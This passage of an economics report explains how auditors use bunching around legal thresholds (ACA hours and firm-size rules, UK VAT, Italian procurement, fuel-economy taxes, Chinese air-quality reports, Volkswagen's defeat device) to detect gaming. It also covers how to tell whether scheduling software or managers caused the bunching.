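Few workers were at risk of having their hours cut, since at most 5 percent of the workforce held jobs that the mandate covered but that came without an offer of insurance. If employers moved one in five of them below 30 hours, part-time work would rise by at most 1 percentage point nationally. As Dillender and colleagues point out, a study too imprecise to detect a 1-point rise cannot rule out a large effect on the people at risk. Their own estimate of the effect is 0.4 to 0.5 percent of all wage and salary workers. Before the penalties began, Mulligan had predicted that about 4 percent of the workforce would work under 30 hours solely to avoid the law's taxes on full-time work, though that figure also includes workers who would choose shorter hours to keep their insurance subsidies.

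The recession made such a small effect harder to isolate. Involuntary part-time work jumped in 2008 and 2009 and then fell slowly. Comparing the years before and after the law requires predicting how fast involuntary part-time work would have fallen without it, and a modest error in that prediction can be as large as the effect.

The studies also used different comparison groups. The industries and occupations that Mathur and coauthors treated as less exposed were still subject to the mandate, so any response there would have made the mandate's effect look smaller than it was. Using Hawaii as the comparison avoids this problem but relies on one unusual state. On balance, the evidence favors a real response among low-wage workers, because studies with two quite different designs both found one where the incentive is strongest. The total number of workers affected remains uncertain.

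These studies compare groups over time. No published study appears to estimate bunching in the strict sense, by fitting a counterfactual distribution to hours records around the 30-hour line. The closest example within the same law concerns income. Kucko, Rinz and Solow (2018) used tax data to study the federal poverty level, where crossing the line brings a large gain, so people have a reason to report more income. They found bunching only among the self-employed, and linked survey data suggested that it probably did not reflect changes in how much people worked. An employer's payroll may be a better record of conduct than a self-employed person's tax return, but that finding is a reason to check whether recorded hours match the hours people worked.

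A bunching study of the 30-hour rule would also have to look for workers whose hours went up. ADP Research Institute gives the example of a worker paid $20 an hour whose insurance premium is $7,800 a year. The premium adds 25 percent to the cost of each hour if the worker works 30 hours a week, but only 19 percent at 40 hours. An employer that has to pay for insurance anyway may therefore prefer fewer people working longer weeks. The gap just above 30 hours would then be larger than the pile-up below it. An analyst who widened the window until the two matched, as Kleven and Waseem did with tax records, would get the wrong answer.

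### Staying below 50 workers

The same law gives some employers a reason to limit the size of their workforce. An employer with 49 full-time workers and no health plan owes nothing, but one with 50 owes the penalty for 20 of them, since the first 30 are exempt. At the 2026 rate this is $66,800 a year. For 2017, Mulligan calculated that hiring the 50th worker could cost an employer the equivalent of up to $68,987 in salary. This is more than that year's penalty because employers can deduct salaries from taxable income but not the penalty.

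To estimate how many businesses were staying small for this reason, Mulligan commissioned an online survey of 745 managers and owners in March 2017. Questions about staff numbers and benefits came before any mention of the law, so that political opinions would not affect the answers. Larger businesses are usually more likely to offer health insurance, but the share offering it dipped among those with 30 to 49 full-time workers and was much higher just above 50. After adjusting for other benefits, pay, industry and errors in measuring size, Mulligan estimated that employers with 30 to 49 full-time equivalents were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer insurance than expected.

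Mulligan interprets these extra employers without insurance as businesses that would have grown past the threshold if not for the law. About 6.2 million people worked for employers of this size, and 26.7 percent of them is 1.66 million workers. At an average of 43.4 workers per business, that is 38,327 businesses.

Mulligan's range of 28,000 to 50,000 businesses comes from a separate calculation and is not a margin of error around this figure. The calculation uses a larger government survey to compare employment by size of business in 2013–14 and 2015–16. It assumes, among other things, that each business still employing 50 or more people in total had eliminated ten positions. If the true number were five, there would be twice as many such businesses.

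The small sample creates more uncertainty. The 26.7-point estimate has a standard error of 9.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 46 points, or roughly 10,000 to 66,000 businesses. The result also depends on the year used to measure employer size. Mulligan's preferred version corrects for measurement error using the number of full-time workers in March 2017. Using the number in 2016, the year that determined an employer's status for 2017, reduces the estimate to 7.9 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

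Alternatively, these businesses may have dropped their insurance without changing size. More than half of the 26.7-point gap came from employers that had dropped coverage in the previous six months. Mulligan replies that this would not explain why employment at businesses with 25 to 49 employees jumped after 2014 relative to employment at those with 50 to 99. That jump supports the idea that businesses responded to the threshold, but it had disappeared by 2018. A response by 38,327 businesses would also be remarkably large, since only about 82,000 employers in the country had 50 to 74 employees in 2014.

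The survey recorded staff numbers in brackets such as 40 to 49, so it cannot show whether businesses cluster at 49. The estimate that the law eliminated about 250,000 positions is weaker still, because it assumes that each business gave up about six full-time equivalents, which the survey did not measure.

### The records an auditor would need

To test for bunching at 30 hours, an auditor needs each worker's daily hours and paid leave, along with the dates of the employer's measurement periods. A calendar-year average would cover the wrong months if the employer measures from October to October. The files should also include workers who joined or left during the period, since an employer can lower hours by replacing full-time staff with part-time staff. Job titles and locations would show whether the pattern is confined to one group of workers or one manager.

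The auditor must also know whether the employer had a reason to keep workers below the threshold. To determine this, the auditor needs the previous year's full-time-equivalent count, combined across companies under common ownership, and a record of who was offered coverage and at what price. Employers that already insure people working 20 hours a week save nothing by limiting workers to 29 hours, so they are a useful comparison group.

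Government records can supply part of this. Employers report to the IRS how many full-time workers they have each month and their offers of coverage. Since 2024, employers with as few as ten returns have had to file electronically, according to Experian's *ACA Compliance Guidelines for Employers* (2025). The forms do not list hours, so they can show how an employer classified a worker but not how close that worker came to 30 hours a week. Washington State's unemployment insurance records include hours, and Wething used them to study swings in low-wage workers' earnings between 2006 and 2016. These records could support a first bunching study based on quarterly averages, but they would not show each employer's measurement period.

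An auditor with complete payroll data can test for gaming by shifting the dates of the measurement period. Suppose someone works 32 hours a week in the first half of one year and 26 in the second, then 26 and 32 the next year. If the employer measures by calendar year, both averages are 29, but the average for the 12 months starting in the middle of the first year is 26. If workers' averages cluster just below 30 in the employer's own periods but scatter when the auditor shifts the dates, a custom of working 29-hour weeks cannot explain the cluster. The test fails if the same seasonal pattern repeats every year, or if the employer holds everyone to 29 hours every week, as a manager who obeys a scheduling program's warnings might. The auditor would then have to rely on the comparison with employers that already insure their part-time staff.

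## Revenue, procurement and emissions limits

Economists have looked for bunching in business turnover, public contracts, fuel economy and air pollution, as well as in working hours. The meaning of bunching in each case depends on how closely the decision-maker controls the quantity and how easily someone can misreport it.

### Turnover and the VAT threshold

A business charges its customers value-added tax (VAT) and passes it to the government, less the VAT it has paid its own suppliers. A UK business must register for VAT once its taxable turnover over twelve months passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004–05 to £81,000 in 2014–15 and is now £90,000. A registered business owes VAT on all its taxable sales, so the threshold is a notch. Suppose a hairdresser takes just over £81,000 a year from customers who will not pay more. Once she registers, £13,500 of her takings is VAT, at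 a rate of 20 percent. If she can reclaim £2,000 on her supplies, she is £11,500 a year worse off.

*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) uses linked VAT and corporation tax records for 968,353 UK companies from 2004 to 2015, with about 3.5 million yearly turnover figures. The researchers calculated how far each figure was from that year's VAT threshold, grouped these distances into £1,000 bins and estimated the counterfactual distribution by fitting a fifth-degree polynomial, leaving out a window from £14,000 below the threshold to £24,000 above it. The excess below the threshold was 1.36 times the average height of the counterfactual, with a standard error of 0.20. Bunching appeared every year even as the threshold changed, and there was none at round numbers, so habit is an unlikely explanation.

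The pile-up below the threshold was less sharp than in most studies of notches, and the gap above it was small. One likely reason is that 43 percent of the companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily. A company that sells mainly to other registered businesses loses little by charging VAT, because its customers can reclaim it, and registration lets the company reclaim the VAT on its own purchases. Another reason is that the law counts only taxable turnover, while the corporation tax records also include exempt sales and exports, so some companies that appear to be above the threshold were legally below it.

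Liu and colleagues then separated companies that were likely to register voluntarily from those that were not. Among companies unlikely to register, the excess was about 0.5 in the industries that sold least to final consumers and about 1.4 in those that sold most. Among companies likely to register, it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, with no pattern across industries. Bunching was therefore strongest where the tax was most costly to companies, which suggests that the tax caused it.

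A company can lower its reported turnover by selling less or by hiding sales. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the bunching came from each, but they found some evidence in the companies' costs. Suppose a company with sales of £90,000 and costs of £45,000 wants to report £80,000. If it sells less, its costs should fall to about £40,000, still half of turnover. If it hides £10,000 of cash sales and keeps deducting all its costs, the ratio rises to 56 percent. Among unregistered companies, costs including salaries rose sharply relative to turnover just below the threshold, while costs excluding salaries did not. This fits hidden sales, since a company that hides sales may also leave purchases out of its accounts, but it can't omit wages as easily because the tax authority can check them. The pattern also fits companies that turned work away and kept their staff.

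A follow-up, *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024), points more toward real changes. It used yearly changes in the threshold to separate the effect of being near it from the effect of company size. Turnover growth, which averaged 7 percent a year, slowed by up to 2 percentage points near the threshold. Growth in costs slowed similarly, though the estimates were less precise. To fake this, a company would have to understate its sales, purchases and payroll together, which would require suppliers and employees to cooperate. Taken together, the two studies suggest that most of the response was probably real and some was misreporting.

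The follow-up also shows a weakness in the original estimate, whose polynomial treated companies more than £14,000 below the threshold as unaffected. Growth began to slow about £22,000 below the threshold, so, as with the Finnish payroll tax, the law probably changed some of the counts that analysts used as a baseline.

In a survey for HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, 20 percent of unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted acting to stay below it. Of those, 47 percent had closed the business or stopped advertising, 21 percent had turned down work, and 16 percent had asked customers to buy the materials themselves. A builder whose customers buy the bricks accurately records less turnover for the same work. Another 10 percent had split the business, in some cases illegally, and the two halves would appear in a histogram of turnover as ordinary small firms.

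The pile-up of businesses just below the UK's VAT registration threshold moved up with the threshold each year until the government froze it at £85,000, according to *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023) by the OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster. Inflation then pushed more businesses' turnover up towards the threshold. The OBR expected the number holding down their turnover to rise from 23,000 in 2017–18 to 44,000 in 2025–26, though the government has since raised the threshold.

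Counts of businesses in broad turnover bands cannot show whether businesses bunch just below a threshold. Eastern Eye's *Small UK businesses curb growth to avoid £90k VAT threshold* reported that 683,700 businesses had turnover below £90,000 in the year to December 2025, up from 671,000, while the number between £90,000 and £150,000 fell from 306,300 to 280,400. Advisers took this as a sign of clustering, but a weak economy could produce the same change.

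### The value of public works

A public body largely decides the official value of its building projects, whereas a business cannot fully control what its customers spend. In Italy, an engineer on the public body's staff estimates the value from a list of standard costs before firms bid. The estimate is the most the body will pay, and between 2000 and 2005 firms competed by offering discounts from it.

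The estimate also determined how freely the body could choose the bidders. Above €300,000, it could not limit the auction to invited firms except after a disaster or in similarly extreme conditions. It then had to justify the decision to the national anticorruption authority and invite at least 15 firms. Below €300,000, it could limit the auction on broader grounds and invite as few as five firms, and below €200,000 the procedure was simpler still. Manipulating the estimate to get under these thresholds was unlawful.

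Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Procurement with Manipulation*, examined 35,100 projects worth between €150,000 and €500,000. They estimate about 400 extra contracts just below €200,000 (standard error 74) and 253 just below €300,000 (standard error 38).

Most of the manipulation came from bodies whose heads the central government appoints, such as ministries and the national road authority. They had 274 excess contracts at the lower threshold and 156 at the upper one. Municipalities and provinces, which elected officials run, showed no clear bunching. Coviello and colleagues suggest that this is because elected officials fear a scandal, but managers in the appointed bodies were also better educated and handled more contracts. Appointment was also a main predictor of whether a contract fell just below a threshold in a machine-learning model with more than 100 candidate variables,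 though the best version of the model explained only about 1 percent of the variation. An auditor could use such results to decide which kind of public body to examine, but not to identify the manipulated contracts.

Coviello and colleagues estimated how manipulation affected the projects by predicting outcomes near each threshold from contracts farther away, then comparing the predictions with the actual outcomes. The table gives their estimates for appointed bodies.

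| Outcome | Average near €200,000 | Effect of manipulation | Average near €300,000 | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions limited to invited firms | 38.2% | +9.6 points | 32.9% | +25.9 points |
| Number of bidders | 31.9 | −1.5 | 38.9 | −9.2 |
| Winning discount | 18.6% | +0.8 points | 18.2% | −2.1 points |
| Length of the works | 228 days | −25 days | 256 days | −36 days |
| Delay past the deadline | 65 days | −11 days | 71 days | −25 days |
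| Cost overrun | 9.4% | −1.6 points | 9.1% | −3.2 points |
| Winner had a contract from the same body in the past year | 18.4% | +4.2 points | 21.8% | +10.2 points |

Although the officials broke the rule, the projects went better on most measures. Officials seem to have used their freedom to rehire contractors who had performed well, since repeat awards were more common after good work. The works may also have been shorter because officials trimmed the projects to fit under the threshold. Lower overruns are harder to explain by trimming. They are also evidence against the idea that engineers simply wrote down too low a price, because that should have made overruns larger.

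A July 2006 reform that lowered the €300,000 threshold to €100,000 provides a check. The share of appointed bodies' contracts in the range just below €300,000 fell by about half. Their projects in that range then took 29 percent longer and had 92 percent longer delays, compared with elected bodies' projects and with contracts of other sizes. The €200,000 threshold remained in force only for urgent or unforeseeable works, and bunching there continued only for those works.

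The good results may not carry over to other countries. Coviello and colleagues cite research on Czech and Hungarian procurement in which similar bunching was associated with higher prices and with contracts going to firms with anonymous owners or political connections. In US federal purchasing, though, manipulated contracts again performed better. Bunching below a procurement threshold is good evidence that officials avoided a rule, but an auditor has to check how the contracts turned out to learn whether anyone was harmed.

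### Fuel-economy ratings

A laboratory test determines the fuel economy that carmakers report, but they can adjust a car after seeing preliminary results. In *Car Notches* (2010), Sallee and Slemrod looked for such adjustments around two kinds of US threshold.

The Gas Guzzler Tax changes at ratings that end in .5. A car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon owes $5,400, and one rated at 14.5 owes $4,500. The other thresholds come from rounding. The label on a new car shows fuel economy in whole numbers, so a highway rating of 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 as 30. For the cars in the study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first multiplied the highway test result by 0.78, because drivers got fewer miles per gallon on the road than in the laboratory. A test result of 37.8 became 29 on the label, while 37.9 became 30.

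To study the tax, Sallee and Slemrod used the fuel economy ratings of 1,221 models from 1991 to 2009. Ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common if nobody responds to the tax, but 99 models ended in .4 and 150 in .5. Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 7 times in 10,000. Fitting a polynomial to the ratings, to allow for the slope of the distribution, hardly changed the result. Because the thresholds are only one mile per gallon apart, this comparison is more useful than searching for a long gap above each threshold.

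Cars too efficient to owe the tax showed no such pattern, and neither did light trucks, which are exempt. Among taxed cars, a model with twice the sales was about 3 percentage points more likely to be on the favorable side. This makes sense if redesigning a car costs the same no matter how many the company sells. The published version, Sallee and Slemrod (2012), reports that carmakers also moved ratings across the rounding points on labels. The tax doesn't change at those points, so the companies must have expected buyers to care about the number on the label.

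Carmakers can improve a rating by fitting lighter parts, better tires or a spoiler, all of which save fuel on the road too. Repeating the test until the car does better helps less, because the rules require companies to report and average all valid results. A more questionable method is the "skip shift", which forces the driver of a manual car to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe that carmakers install it to reduce the tax, and drivers can buy kits that claim to disable it. A car with a disabled skip shift keeps a rating it no longer deserves, but it looks the same in the histogram as a car with better tires.

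### Reported air quality

Chinese cities have published a daily air pollution index since 2000. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day", and from 2003 a city needed at least 292 blue sky days a year, or 80 percent, to qualify for a national environmental award. The requirement rose to 85 percent in 2007. Local governments reported the figures that the central government used to judge them.

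In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) tested each city's daily reports from 2001 to 2010 for a jump in the density at the cutoff. They found one in the reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across) in about half of the cities. Officials can close factories on a bad day, but wind also affects pollution, so they cannot reliably finish at 99 instead of 101. A sharp jump is therefore much stronger evidence of false reporting here than in contract values or turnover. Ghanem and Zhang also compared conditions on different days and found that suspicious reports tended to occur when false reporting was hardest to detect.

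Yuyu Chen and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, found a similar jump in the reports of 37 large cities. In the last quarter of the year, award-winning cities that were close to their annual target were less likely to report an index just above 100. This resembles an employer cutting a worker's hours late in a measurement period, except that the officials probably changed the reported index rather than the air quality.

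A jump in the density shows that some reports are false, but not how many. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue sky days were manipulated, depending on the year.

Chen and colleagues found that, despite the false reports, the official index was still significantly correlated with two independent measures, visibility and satellite readings, so the cities had not invented all of their data. *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* reports that readings from monitors at US embassies and consulates in five large cities differed significantly from those of the local governments' stations. These differences are not conclusive evidence of false reporting, because accurate monitors in different neighborhoods can also give different readings.

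Officials can also distort air-quality readings before they are recorded. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reported the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. Cotton lowers the reading every day it is in place, whether the true index is 105 or 180. This shifts the whole distribution without creating a jump at 100, so a density test would probably miss it.

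### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen cheated in a similar way, using software to get its diesel cars past a US limit on nitrogen oxide emissions. The official test ran the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The engine software detected the test from signals such as speed, steering and air pressure, and then ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it switched to settings that let the cars emit up to 40 times the limit, according to the EPA. Volkswagen installed this software, known as a defeat device, in about 11 million cars worldwide, including nearly 500,000 in the United States.

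The software made the car behave like a compliant car during the test rather than aim for a value just under the limit, so a histogram of the test results could have shown no sign of cheating. Suppose the limit is 100, and 50 honest models and 50 cheating models all score between 60 and 90 in the laboratory. There is no spike below 100, and nothing is missing above it, because regulators do not approve cars that fail. If the honest models emit 120 on the road and the cheating ones 2,000, the test results do not show the difference. Fitting a better polynomial would not help, since the false values are spread through the same range as the true ones.

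Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the gap in 2013 by fitting portable analyzers to three diesel cars and driving them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. In September 2015 it admitted using the defeat device, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

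Road measurements are noisy, because hills, traffic and temperature all affect emissions. Even cars without cheating software do worse on the road than in the laboratory, and the EPA corrects its fuel economy figures for this. A result 20 percent over the limit would therefore have proved little. The Volkswagen results were convincing because the gap was so large and because the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit under similar conditions.

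### How the domains compare

The table compares these cases with working hours.

| Running variable | Who controls it | How someone can misreport it | Possible second measurement | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | The employer, apart from absences and shift swaps | Altered timesheets, work off the clock | Door, till or login records | Moderate, and lower for long averages |
| Revenue | The business in part, customers in part | Hidden cash sales, artificially split firms | Costs, card payments, customers' records | Moderate |
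| Contract value | The public body, almost completely | A low estimate, work divided between contracts | Final cost, a new estimate by an outside engineer | Very low |
| Vehicle emissions and fuel economy | The carmaker, through the design and software | Special behavior during the test | Measurements on the road | Low in the laboratory, high on the road |
| City air quality | Many polluters and the weather | Altered reports, blocked sensors | Satellites, visibility, independent monitors | High |

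How an auditor should read a sharp pile-up depends on how much control people have over the quantity and how noisy it is. A public body can estimate a planned contract's value at €199,000 without falsifying any record of past events, so sharpness alone does not show whether the estimate is honest. Nobody can hold a city's air quality index at 99, so a sharp pile-up there suggests a problem with the records. Working hours fall in between. A manager can schedule 29 hours, but late closings and sick colleagues will change the total. If a restaurant's timesheets show exactly 29.0 hours every week while its till logins vary by several hours, the auditor should suspect the timesheets.

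A second measurement is most useful if the decision-maker neither controls it nor expects anyone to check it. Volkswagen's engineers prepared for laboratory tests on rollers, but did not expect anyone to measure emissions on the road with an analyzer in the trunk. An auditor can apply the same idea to working hours by measuring them over different dates from the employer's measurement period. If the only record is the decision-maker's own, as with a small shop's cash sales, an auditor may easily find bunching but still be unable to tell whether the shop sold less or hid some of its sales.

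## Telling an algorithm's work from a person's

Suppose an auditor has shown that hours at a restaurant chain bunch just below 30 because of the health insurance rule. The scheduling program may have caused the bunching, or managers may have caused it by editing the program's schedules. To find out which, the auditor can examine the shape of the bunching, compare employers or records, or test the program itself. Testing the program gives the strongest evidence but requires the most access.

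### How tightly cases cluster

Software can compare thousands of rosters in the time a manager takes to draft one, so it should usually land closer to the cheapest value. Anagol and colleagues, whose model has people choose from scattered options, offer a way to measure that closeness. The average gap between neighboring options, which they call lumpiness (μ), measures the friction. Away from any threshold, and if missing the target in either direction is equally costly, the share of people who end up within a distance x of their target is:

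share within x = 1 − e^(−2x ÷ μ)

If the schedules a manager can arrange for a worker are 4 hours apart on average, 39 percent of workers end up within an hour of the employer's preferred total. If software finds workable schedules that are half an hour apart on average, 98 percent do.

The usual estimator reduces the pile-up to a single count, so friction can look like weak motives. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, it underestimated the response more as the gaps between options widened. An auditor using it to compare manual with automated scheduling might conclude that managers who scheduled by hand cared less about the threshold, when they were only less able to hit it.

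South African tax returns from 2014 to 2018 show a difference of this kind between small businesses that paid a tax practitioner and those that did not. The table covers the three income levels at which the tax rate rose.

| Rise in tax rate | Lumpiness, no practitioner | Lumpiness, with practitioner | Usual elasticity, no practitioner | Usual elasticity, with practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
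| 0 to 7% | R7,300 | R5,200 | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| 7 to 21% | R28,600 | R9,500 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 21 to 28% | R27,200 | R6,400 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Businesses with practitioners bunched more tightly at every threshold, although the estimate of R27,200 is very imprecise. The usual elasticities are indistinguishable between the two groups at the middle and upper thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the estimates differ by a factor of two and their confidence intervals do not overlap, although Anagol and colleagues describe the two groups' elasticities as indistinguishable. At the middle threshold, their own method gives an elasticity of 0.50 for businesses without a practitioner and 0.26 for those with one, so the group that bunched more tightly was less responsive. The practitioners may not have caused the tighter bunching, since a business that watches its tax bill closely is probably also more likely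 to pay for help.

At a notch, an auditor can compare the unresponsive shares of two groups. In the earlier example with 1,000 workers in each one-hour bin, 1,200 of the 2,000 workers in the dominated region stayed there. Suppose employers with better scheduling software leave only 200 in that region.

| | More friction | Less friction |
|---|---|---|
| Workers left between 30 and 32 hours | 1,200 | 200 |
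| Unresponsive share | 60% | 10% |
| Excess mass | 800 | 1,800 |
| Response distance | 800 ÷ (0.4 × 1,000) = 2 hours | 1,800 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000) = 2 hours |

The response distance stays at two hours because the employers' costs are the same. An auditor who compared only the excess mass might wrongly conclude that the second group had more to gain from staying under the threshold.

This calculation follows Kleven and Waseem in treating everyone left in the dominated region as unresponsive. In the model with scattered options, some of those employers did respond but had no better schedule available. Anagol and colleagues found in simulations that the correction for unresponsive cases then overstates the response. The correction multiplies the excess by 2.5 in the first column and by 1.1 in the second, so the error would mostly affect the group with more friction. The shape of the pile-up below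 the threshold can help an auditor choose between the models, because scattered options spread it out, while Kleven and Waseem's model predicts a tight one.

Applying this to AI means extrapolating from studies of taxpayers. No one appears to have measured whether scheduling software lowers the unresponsive share. A careful manager, or a spreadsheet rule that rejects any total of 30 or more, could also leave only 10 percent of workers in the dominated region. Software also doesn't always produce a tight cluster, because a program that allows for late closings might schedule workers for 28 hours. A sharp pile-up is therefore weak evidence that a program was responsible.

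### Before and after adoption

A change in bunching when software arrives is better evidence. The closest precedent is *Hundreds and thousands* (Breunig, Deutscher and Hamilton, 2022), which examined a 10 percent sample of Australian individual tax returns from 1991 to 2018 and found that refunds bunched at round amounts. In 2018, a typical taxpayer was 70 percent more likely to be owed A$1,000 than A$999. There was no significant bunching at multiples of A$100 in 1991, but it grew as electronic returns spread and tax agents adapted to them.

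Electronic returns that people prepared themselves also bunched, but only about half as much as those from agents. The agents therefore seem to have added to the technology's effect, or to have attracted clients who especially liked round refunds. Some agents may also have liked round numbers, since those who delivered more round refunds were more likely to charge fees ending in zero. Round refund amounts have no legal meaning, and the agents were people using software, so the study illustrates the method but is not evidence about automated gaming.

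A slow national change is hard to attribute to any one cause, but a program's effect is easier to isolate when workplaces adopt it at different times. Suppose a chain installs a scheduling program in half of its restaurants in March and in the other half in September. Between February and April, the share of workers with schedules just under 30 hours rises from 8 to 18 percent in the first group and stays at 8 percent in the second. All the restaurants face the same law and the same season, so neither explains the difference. If the second group's share also rises to about 18 percent after September, there is stronger evidence that the program caused the increase.

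An auditor may not know when each employer adopted its software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had this problem with German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred adoption dates from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. An auditor could similarly look for the week in which an employer's shift lengths suddenly became more varied. The auditor should not use the bunching itself to find the date, because bunching would then seem to follow adoption even if the software had no effect.

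Employers also choose whether to adopt scheduling software, and those who want to limit hours may be the first to buy it. Assad and colleagues faced the same problem and used adoption decisions at headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because those decisions are less likely to reflect conditions at one station. They found that adoption raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. The approach would work less well for working hours, because a head office that buys scheduling software may also tell its managers to cap hours. Forever 21's leaked memo shows that head offices give such orders. The auditor would then be measuring the combined effect of the order and the software.

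### Switching vendors

When several vendors sell scheduling software, the auditor can follow employers who switch between them. A simple model separates what belongs to the employer from what belongs to the vendor:

share of workers just under 30 hours = employer effect + vendor effect + year effect + error

The same employer appears under both vendors, so any lasting trait of the employer, such as a habit of using short shifts, cancels out of the comparison.

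*The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization* (Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of model to US tax returns from 2011 to 2020. It estimates that a preparer one standard deviation better at reducing taxes lowers a client's effective tax rate, the share of income that goes to tax, by 0.5 percentage points. Two checks support the conclusion that preparers cause this difference. Clients' tax savings showed no trend before they switched preparers, and moving to a worse preparer reduced the savings about as much as moving to a better one increased them.

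Breunig and colleagues found similar effects among Australians who changed agents. When clients moved to an agent one standard deviation more prone to bunching, their refunds rose by $41 if bunching was measured at zero, or $52 if it was measured at multiples of $100. The effect remained when they focused on clients who left at the same time as many others, usually because the agent was closing or shrinking. Those clients probably didn't leave to get a bigger refund. An auditor could look for a similar event, such as a vendor withdrawing a product and forcing its customers to switch.

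Without such an event, a product's effect is hard to separate from the motives of those who chose it. Avivi and colleagues found that the preparers who saved clients the most tax also had clients who were audited more often. They could not tell whether those preparers encouraged evasion or attracted people who already wanted to evade. Similarly, an employer that has just decided to keep workers under 30 hours may switch to a product that makes this easy. The model controls for lasting differences between employers, but not for a policy change that coincides with the switch. The study also provides little evidence about software, because it groups people who used only tax software with people who prepared their own returns.

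### Two records of the same event

If an event leaves more than one record, an auditor can find the stage at which bunching first appears. Tuttle (2025) did this with US drug cases in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*. Trafficking 50 grams or more of crack cocaine carried a ten-year mandatory minimum sentence until 2010, when Congress raised the threshold to 280 grams. A prosecutor who wants a long sentence benefits from an amount at or above the threshold.

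The share of sentenced cases with 280 to 290 grams rose from about 0.5 percent before the change to 3.8 percent afterward. The increase was 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 for white defendants. Before 2010, the distribution of amounts between 60 and 280 grams was almost identical in the two groups, so differences in the underlying cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

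The amounts of crack in prosecutors' case files bunched at 280 grams, but the amounts that police seized did not. The bunching therefore seems to have arisen after cases reached the prosecutors, because a change in behavior by dealers or police should also have shown up in the seizures. The share of case files with 280 to 290 grams rose by 7.8 percentage points, or by about 2.4 points if all files with a missing amount fell outside that range. A drop in cases between 50 and 280 grams accounts for about 80 percent of the increase, although the confidence interval runs from 48 to 114 percent. This suggests that prosecutors mostly raised smaller amounts to the threshold rather than bargaining larger amounts down to it.

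The mismatch between seizures and charges doesn't prove that prosecutors falsified anything, because the law lets them count drugs that nobody seized, such as drugs an informant reported or other members of a conspiracy sold. In June 2013 the Supreme Court required stronger proof of the facts that trigger a mandatory minimum. The share of prosecutors' files in the 280-to-290-gram range then fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 percent in 2014–2016, so some of the earlier amounts had probably been hard to prove.

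About 30 percent of prosecutors accounted for the bunching, and two other methods that allow for chance gave figures between 22 and 30 percent. But Tuttle could not single out any individual, because each prosecutor had few cases and their offices did not assign cases at random. An estimate of how many people respond to a threshold can be fairly reliable even when the evidence against each person is weak.

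Scheduling software can leave records of the program's draft schedules, the manager's edits, the clock times and the payroll. Suppose 8 percent of workers are just under a legal threshold of 30 hours in the drafts, but 20 percent are in the schedules that managers publish. The managers' edits then produced most of the pile-up. If the drafts already show 20 percent, the program or its settings produced it. If the pile-up appears in the payroll but not in the clock times, somebody may have altered the hours, though a lawful adjustment such as adding paid leave could also explain the difference. Comparing drafts with published schedules is possible only if the employer kept the drafts, and many may have no reason to.

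### Ranking the decision-makers

An auditor with dozens of employers or products to examine must decide where to look first. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) presents a method for this, developed with US health insurance in mind. The government pays private Medicare insurers more for enrollees with more diagnoses, so an insurer can profit by reporting illnesses its enrollees do not have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

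In their model, an insurer whose enrollees have a true diagnosis rate of d* reports the rate d that maximizes:

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

R is the government's payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate. A lower λ means more gaming. Nobody can calculate λ from the reported rate alone, because the true rate is unknown.

Ranking insurers by their reported illness rates can fail to show which ones exaggerate most. Suppose an insurer with a true rate of d* reports a rate of d. Its payment equals d, and its cost of exaggerating equals λ(d − d*)². Payment minus cost is highest when the insurer reports d* + 1 ÷ (2λ). Insurer A has a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5 percent, so it reports 10 percent. Insurer B has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12 percent, so it reports 13.7 percent. A exaggerates by 5 percentage points, three times as much as B, even though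 B reports the higher rate.

Chang and colleagues prove that an analyst can still find the right order by estimating what each insurer would have reported for the other's enrollees. A would have reported 17 percent for B's enrollees, where B reported 13.7 percent, and B would have reported 6.7 percent for A's enrollees, where A reported 10 percent. A's rate is higher in both groups. In practice, the analyst trains a model to predict reports from the enrollees' characteristics and the insurer's identity, then changes the identity and predicts again.

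They tested the method on invented data with 20 decision-makers. When the populations differed strongly, auditing the seven decision-makers ranked highest by the best causal method caught, on average, 86 percent of the five worst offenders. An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual cases, caught 52 percent, and choosing seven at random would catch 35 percent. Ranking by payout could do worse than random, because the worst offenders in these data had the healthiest populations. When the populations were alike, the causal method did no better than the anomaly detector.

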